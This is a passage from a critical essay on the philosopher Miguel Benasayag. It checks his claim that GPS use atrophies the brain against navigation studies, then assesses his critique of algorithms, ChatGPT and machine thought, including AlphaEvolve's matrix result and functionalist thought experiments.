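The versions also differ on the finding. A "poorly developed" area may never have grown, whereas an atrophied area has shrunk. To show shrinkage, researchers would need to scan the same drivers before and after they began using GPS, rather than only compare the two cities at the end. Even the 2024 design would leave the cause unclear, because London drivers must memorise the city to get a licence. That training, rather than GPS use in Paris, could explain a difference between the groups.

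### What published studies of navigation found

Part of the story may come from well-known research on London taxi drivers. The research concerns the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need for remembering places and events. The review *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain* (2020) describes how Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared licensed drivers with other people. The drivers had a larger posterior (rear) hippocampus and a smaller anterior (front) one, and both differences were greater in those who had driven for longer.

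Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, then followed people through the training, which required them to learn some 25,000 streets. They scanned 79 trainees and 31 other men, and scanned most of them again three to four years later. Among those who returned for the second scan, the posterior hippocampus had grown in the 39 trainees who qualified. It had not changed in the 20 who failed or in the men who never trained.

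This study comes closest to Benasayag's account, but it supports only the milder version. If Paris drivers with GPS never memorised their city, after three years their brains might well look less developed than London drivers' brains without having lost anything. Woollett and Maguire had no Paris group, did not study GPS and found no atrophy. Their result also counts against the idea that recycling needs centuries, since these adults' brains changed measurably within four years. The best hint in Benasayag's favour is an earlier comparison they cite, in which retired drivers showed the opposite pattern to working ones, which suggests that the growth may fade when drivers stop using what they learned.

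*Study: GPS navigation 'switches off' parts of the brain* (PsyPost, 2017), a text by University College London, reports that when people follow a satnav, the brain areas that would otherwise simulate possible routes stay idle. This finding concerns activity during a task and does not show that those areas shrink.

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) provides the strongest evidence of a lasting effect. It tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes without GPS. Those who had used GPS more over their lives noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps, although the correlations were weak, at around −0.2. Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. The more hours these drivers had used GPS in between, the more they had declined on three of the eleven measures, with correlations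 of up to −0.68. Heavy users had not thought their sense of direction was worse to begin with, so Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS probably caused the decline, but they warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few people.

Dahmani and Bohbot did not scan anyone's brain, and they called for research on what long-term GPS use does to the hippocampus. In 2020, three years after Benasayag first mentioned the taxi drivers in Pratiques, they wrote that no earlier study had examined the long-term effects of GPS use on unaided navigation. Benasayag also locates the damage in unnamed "subcortical nuclei", but the subcortical nucleus that Dahmani and Bohbot discuss, the caudate, handles learned sequences such as "turn left at the next corner". Following GPS resembles that kind of navigation, so it might be expected to exercise the caudate rather than damage it.

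Two studies from 2025 complicate this picture. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) surveyed and tested 895 drivers with an average age of 71. Those who used GPS more often did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory, but they rated their sense of direction lower and drove more. This suggests that some people turn to GPS because they lack confidence, and that it helps them keep driving. Morrissey and colleagues tested each person only once, so they could not see whether anyone's abilities had declined.

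Zheng, Boogaart and colleagues (2025), in *Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills elicit changes in task-related networks*, randomly assigned 75 young adults to ten two-hour sessions of navigating a virtual city, memorising words or watching videos. The navigation group got better at finding their way, but their hippocampi did not grow. Instead, the pattern of connections between brain areas during memory tasks changed. This is compatible with the findings on London drivers, who practise for years rather than a few weeks. But it shows that a skill can improve without any visible change in the size of a brain area, and it may be possible to lose a skill in the same way. Benasayag's comparison with muscle assumes that size and skill change together.

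Other writers share his worry about skills. *The extended hollowed mind* (2025) uses the term "navigational atrophy" for the decay of an ability, without claiming that tissue has shrunk. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) still relies on Dahmani and Bohbot for the long-term effect, and says only that heavy use "may" impair spatial memory. It adds that navigation tools designed to teach people a mental map seem to preserve that memory. If 120 studies had confirmed the finding, it would be more prominent in this literature.

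## The critique of algorithms and artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2026

In his books since 2018, Benasayag uses his theory of the living to criticise schools, companies and governments. His criticism starts with how computers represent the world and ends with people who think of themselves as machines in need of improvement. Little of it depends on whether using GPS shrinks part of the brain.

### How people become profiles

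Benasayag explains (Liaudat and Benasayag) that a digital model represents a continuous segment of reality as a separate point. A thermometer that reports every minute, for example, produces a list of numbers, while a person in the room feels the air slowly getting stuffy. He calls the technique fantastic but says living things do not relate to the world this way.

The contrast between continuous life and discrete digital models is too simple. DNA stores hereditary information in four chemical letters, and a neuron either fires or does not. Engineers can also reconstruct a continuous sound from separate samples if they sample often enough to capture its highest frequency. A digital model usually loses more through what its designers leave out than through the conversion to discrete values. Benasayag's argument is stronger when it concerns the institutions that decide what to measure.

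*Fonctionner ou exister?* ("Functioning or existing?", 2018) describes a shift from the individual to the profile. Marsiglia (2020), in *Miguel Benasayag, Fonctionner ou exister?*, a sympathetic review of the Italian edition, explains that individuals think of themselves as independent and make contracts with each other, while a profile is only a point through which information passes, fully visible to anyone who wants to check it. People even come to want evaluation, because they hope to perform well.

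*La Tyrannie des algorithmes* (2019), a dialogue with the French anthropologist Régis Meyran, takes this argument into politics. Steven Rendall translated it into English as *The Tyranny of Algorithms* (Benasayag, 2021). *La condición antropológica del hombre algorítmico* (Gozalo Salellas, 2023) summarises its account of "post-democracy". For Benasayag, democracy depends on conflict with people who are different, and a system that predicts and manages behaviour does not need that conflict. Power also becomes harder to confront. Revolutionaries could storm the Winter Palace in 1917, but nobody can take over the digital economy by occupying the offices of Google or IBM. Gozalo Salellas suggests that Elon Musk's arrival at Twitter's headquarters shows who can still conquer such a place.

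Counting people can also protect them. A poor student may do better in an anonymous exam than with a teacher who looks down on the student's family, and campaigners need statistics to prove that a bank discriminates. Anjirbag's (2021) review, also titled *The Tyranny of Algorithms*, describes the book's target more narrowly, as social, financial and government decisions that consider only efficiency or profit. That complaint is reasonable, although it applies equally to a bad rule a clerk follows on paper.

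Anjirbag liked the dialogue and found it easy to follow. Buzz Magazine's *Compact but densely cerebral* (2021) calls the book an "aghast take on the excesses of maths-based politicking". Gozalo Salellas, who is more critical, found brilliant diagnoses in it but thought the conversation was too loose to follow the structure set out in the table of contents. He notes that even the chapter on post-democracy has only a few passages that clarify the idea.

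### Functioning and existing

Benasayag calls the life of a profile "functioning", which means performing well or badly by a given measure. "Existing" means living in a situation whose meaning is still open. He told Parera and colleagues that it has become fashionable to tell dying patients the truth, for instance that they have four hours left. He considers this only information, and thinks it might kill the patient. He uses "truth" to mean whatever helps people find their way in the situation they share.

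He also gives the example of a cake his daughters baked when his mother turned ninety-four. They spent two hours on it and made a mess, and it did not occur to them to buy one. Everybody understands why they took the trouble, but if someone refuses to use a GPS, people ask why anyone would choose to get lost. He told Puiggrós and Cannelotto (2025), in *Ya somos cyborgs*, that society lacks an "alternative aesthetic", an attractive idea of a good life that does not consist of saving time. He accepts the objection that only people with money are free to waste time, and says he still has to develop an answer that is not aristocratic.

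Benasayag also uses the idea of functioning to explain why people do so little about environmental threats. Someone who asks only "am I functioning well?" can avoid thinking about a frightening future. That may describe some of his patients, but inaction has more ordinary explanations, such as the cost of acting and the temptation to let other countries go first.

Benasayag does not want to get rid of functioning. According to Marsiglia, he argues in *Fonctionner ou exister?* for a lasting conflict between functioning and existing, in which neither wins. He has since gone further, telling Parera and colleagues that people function most of the time and exist only now and then.

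### The comparison with colonialism

Benasayag uses "algorithmic colonisation" to mean treating life as an incomplete machine and reshaping it to suit computation. He takes the idea of incompleteness from the conquest of the Americas. He says colonisers told Indigenous people and Africans that they were human like everyone else but that their humanity was not yet complete. The colonisers saw difference as a defect and set out to correct it. Benasayag hears the same reasoning from colleagues who say that living things and machines differ only in quantity, which he takes to mean that life should evolve towards the machine.

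He attributes the colonial formula to the sixteenth-century Spanish friar Bartolomé de Las Casas and adds that colonisers used kindness, beatings or torture to complete people's humanity. Las Casas is a poor choice because he denounced Spanish violence and argued that missionaries should convert people by persuasion alone.

The comparison also has a logical gap. A researcher can see life and machines as continuous without ranking machines higher, just as a biologist can believe that mice and humans work by the same chemistry without wanting mice to become human. Benasayag's charge fits the transhumanists he often mentions, who hope to free people from the body and from death, but he applies it to most of biology.

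His views on the new right are also too sweeping. He told Liaudat that it no longer serves homeland, religion or race, only the smooth functioning of the economy. That may describe free-market radicals such as Argentina's president, Javier Milei, but not the many parties that win votes on nation and immigration. He does not think digital technology has to serve neoliberalism, although he says the two are inseparable for now.

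Benasayag looks to Indigenous communities for examples of resistance. In *El cerebro no piensa, piensa el cuerpo* (2024), he and the Argentine essayist Ariel Pennisi retell a story from the philosopher Rodolfo Kusch. A community in Oruro, Bolivia, was offered a lorry to carry its produce and spent a month exorcising it. Benasayag and Pennisi see this as a way of absorbing a foreign technology slowly, and point out that people buy smartphones without any ritual. They also praise a Guaraní community near São Paulo that allows mobile phones only at certain hours. Benasayag told Liaudat a similar story, which he had heard from Raúl Zibechi, about a Guaraní village in Paraguay that stays offline until ten at night. The two Guaraní stories may describe different communities or be versions of one anecdote.

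### What he concedes about AI

ChatGPT was a harder case for Benasayag's critique. He and Pennisi responded to it with *La inteligencia artificial no piensa (el cerebro tampoco)* ("Artificial intelligence does not think (neither does the brain)", 2023). According to a summary from UNTREF, an Argentine university, the book began with a newspaper interview, followed by about three months of conversation and writing.

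Benasayag and Pennisi's main argument is that a body thinks, in a particular situation, and that the brain is one indispensable contributor among several. If thinking were calculation carried out by a brain, they argue, machines would already have won, because machines calculate much better. Benasayag and Pennisi compare thought to the path of an object acted on by several forces. A powerful machine adds a new force and can change the object's direction, even though the machine does not think.

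They also distinguish statistical density from what they call a semantic pole. A language model connects "sky" with "blue" or "clouds" more readily than with "cat" because those words appear together more often. The meaning of "woman", they argue, has changed through history and struggle, so that it now includes "engineer" and "feminist" as well as "mother". The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because those struggles also changed what people wrote, and language models learn from that writing.

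Benasayag and Pennisi accept that people on autopilot work much like ChatGPT. Benasayag told Parera and colleagues that he often surprises himself by giving a good answer without thinking about it, because the brain also works by statistical density. In *Colonizzati e pensanti*, with Madrussan, he went further and said that algorithms can create something entirely new. He now bases his case on meaning, arguing that a machine can generate an image of a sunset but that the sunset is beautiful only to a living being.

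He also regards hybridisation, the mutual change of humans and their tools, as irreversible. Learning the violin changes the player's brain, and during a performance the musician and the instrument work as one. He told Puiggrós and Cannelotto that "we are already cyborgs", even without antennae. For him, the open question is whether people can make the technology part of their own lives before it reshapes them to fit it.

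His best example is a French illustrator who had just finished a comic-book version of *Cerveau augmenté, homme diminué* when ChatGPT became able to generate images. A user could now ask for a sunset on Mars in the style of Delacroix and get four or five versions within thirty seconds. The illustrator fell into a crisis and asked what was left for him. Benasayag advised him to treat the machine's images as one more raw material, never as the finished work. He gives the same advice to journalists and to a teenager who asks ChatGPT what to do about the girl next door.

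This is sensible advice about how to work, but it does not solve the illustrator's economic problem. A publisher may be happy with the thirty-second version and pay nobody to improve it. The advice is also hard to reconcile with Benasayag's claim, repeated in 2026 in Giornale di Brescia's *Crediamo di programmare l’AI, ma sono le macchine a cambiarci*, that people believe they are shaping the machine to their needs while it is shaping them. If that were always true, nobody could use its output as raw material. Benasayag and Pennisi make a more careful claim, that the machine tends to take over unless people limit its use and subordinate it to a project of their own.

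In *Contre-offensive* (2024), Benasayag and Bastien Cany ask what social and political commitment can mean in these conditions. The title is a word Benasayag used in the 1990s for the movements that followed the Zapatista uprising. He told Parera and colleagues that it describes how the Malgré Tout collective works, both politically and scientifically. He and Cany had already written about action in an earlier book, whose Italian edition Porta reviewed warmly in *Miguel Benasayag e Bastien Cany* (2022). There they call mere indignation irresponsible, because the indignant person only thinks that things ought to have gone differently. Porta concludes from the book that awareness and elections are not enough and that people need to try out new forms of solidarity, but she notes that it leaves each reader to work out how.

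### Schools, screens and regulation

In education, Benasayag mainly criticizes the teaching of "competences", general skills that are supposed to let a pupil adapt to any job. He gives the example of Pedrito, a boy who loves botany. Under this approach, Pedrito's enthusiasm is a handicap because he may cling to botany when the market no longer needs it. Benasayag says schools that tell children to "learn to learn" are also telling them to forget, as if the brain were hardware waiting for the next program.

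Benasayag admits that state schools function less well than private ones and calls this an advantage. One of his daughters has classmates who bring the Quran to school and try to convert her to Islam. She brings them a children's book about the origin of the universe, and the exchange delights him. He also rejects international tests, because a child in Patagonia who has to learn the same things as a child in Berlin will always seem behind. But a Patagonian family may want its child to be able to study in Berlin, and a state school that teaches reading badly does the most harm to children whose parents cannot make up for it.

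He thinks trying to stop students from using AI is a lost cause, and wants teachers to work on what students do with its answers. He favours limits for young children. In 2024 he told Liaudat about school rules in Norway and a French plan to ban screens before the age of three, mobile phones before twelve and social networks before fifteen. An expert commission had recommended similar limits to President Emmanuel Macron that spring, but with a minimum age of eleven for a first phone. Benasayag sees regulation as the state's job and says the argument is about whether it should protect the algorithmic economy or people. He does not propose detailed rules for AI companies in these interviews.

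### The Vatican, Avellaneda and the interviews of 2026

Benasayag has said twice that Pope Francis invited him to the Vatican. He told Puiggrós and Cannelotto that the subject was his work on artificial and biological intelligence, and that he said to the pope that "the soul is not enough" to resist algorithmic colonisation. He told Parera and colleagues that the subject was children and algorithms, and that after a large meeting he spoke with Francis more privately and said the answer "cannot be the soul". In both versions Francis replied, "That's why we called you."

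The first version appeared in July 2025, three months after Francis died, but in it Benasayag speaks of him as alive and says they met a month earlier, so the meeting probably took place in early 2025 or shortly before. A web search found no independent record of it. The two subjects could both have come up, and the exchange is the same in substance, but it rests on Benasayag's word. His answer to the question he raised with the pope is "organicity", the way a living whole holds together.

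He continues this work in Argentina at the National University of Avellaneda. Brecha gives his laboratory's full name as "Organisms and artefacts: transformations in the biological and anthropological field", which repeats the title of his 2010 book. In the same October 2026 interview, he warned that AI is endangering life as people know it and that the brain is becoming increasingly separate from the body. Two weeks earlier he had told La Nación that adapting to the machine's time crushes biological and cultural time (Gareca, 2026, *Asimilarse al tiempo de la máquina es aplastar el tiempo biológico*). This is the argument about the cake on a larger scale, since he holds that nobody can speed up the cycles of life without damaging them.

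Benasayag's description of machines is out of date. He told Giornale di Brescia in June 2026 that a machine is completely coherent and transparent and has no ambiguity. That description fits a pocket calculator, but a large language model can contradict itself from one answer to the next, and its developers cannot fully explain why it gave either answer.

### Can a machine reach the frontier?

Benasayag and Pennisi make one firm prediction about capability, that ChatGPT will never be able to stand at a frontier. Their example is artists' break with figurative painting around 1900. They argue that a machine could not grasp such a break because it always looks for the right configuration within what exists. In *Benasayag*, an admiring review of the Italian edition, Mazzeo (2024) adds that for ChatGPT, hypotheses are only recombinations, and quotes the book's claim that the machine produces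 "one commonplace after another".

That verdict was understandable in 2023, but it is no longer tenable. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for designing algorithms, had found a way to multiply certain matrices, or tables of numbers, using fewer multiplications. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. Its method multiplies two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969, applied twice, takes 49. If this is recombination, then recombination can improve on a method that experts had studied for more than fifty years, and the word no longer identifies a limit on what AI can do.

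Benasayag could reply, as he told Madrussan, that a machine might even pose problems nobody has posed before, but that they would be problems of linear logic, whereas human thought is also driven by fear, excitement and joy. Mathematics is then where he should expect machines to succeed. But this reply gives up the original prediction, because it accepts that a machine can work at the frontier of mathematics and excludes it only from frontiers of meaning. If an AI system started a new movement in art, he could still say that the movement existed only for the people who cared about it.

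AlphaEvolve's result has no bearing on Benasayag's claims about bodies and meaning, because they are not predictions about what a machine will produce. People chose the matrix problem and decided what would count as a better answer, and nothing in the result shows that the system cared whether the method took 48 multiplications or 49. Benasayag told Madrussan that adding a consciousness module to a machine would mean "one more app", because the great difference is the body, with its sensations and drives.

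### Does a machine lack "the whole"?

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system works, whatever its material. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended a version of this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves as before. It would be strange if the mind disappeared at one particular chip, and just as strange if it faded away while the person sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers concludes that the mind depends on the system's organisation rather than its biological material.

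Benasayag replies that people who ask what a machine lacks expect him to name a missing part, but it lacks "the whole". In his view, adding modules can never turn an aggregate into an organism. On this view, the thought experiment supports his point, since the surgeons' chips work only because a living person already holds them together.

That explains the first chip better than the last. By the end no biological neuron remains, and Benasayag has to say either that the person still thinks or that the whole disappeared at some point during the replacement. He could point out that the rest of the body is still alive, but a functionalist can extend the experiment to the heart, the gut and the glands. Adding parts doesn't distinguish machines from organisms either, since the cochlear implants he studied for years are added modules that patients' brains learn to use.

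The functionalist can also accept that the whole matters and ask what it consists of. If the whole consists of parts that keep one another going, as in Kant's description of an organism, then it is a kind of organisation. Maturana and Varela defined a living system by this kind of organisation and left open what the system was made of. Present AI systems lack this organisation, since they do not repair their chips or find their own electricity, and they do not die if they fail to. Benasayag therefore has good reason to deny that today's machines are alive, but not to claim that no machine ever could be. If engineers built a machine that produced and maintained its own parts and could perish, he would have to call it an organism or name something else it lacked.
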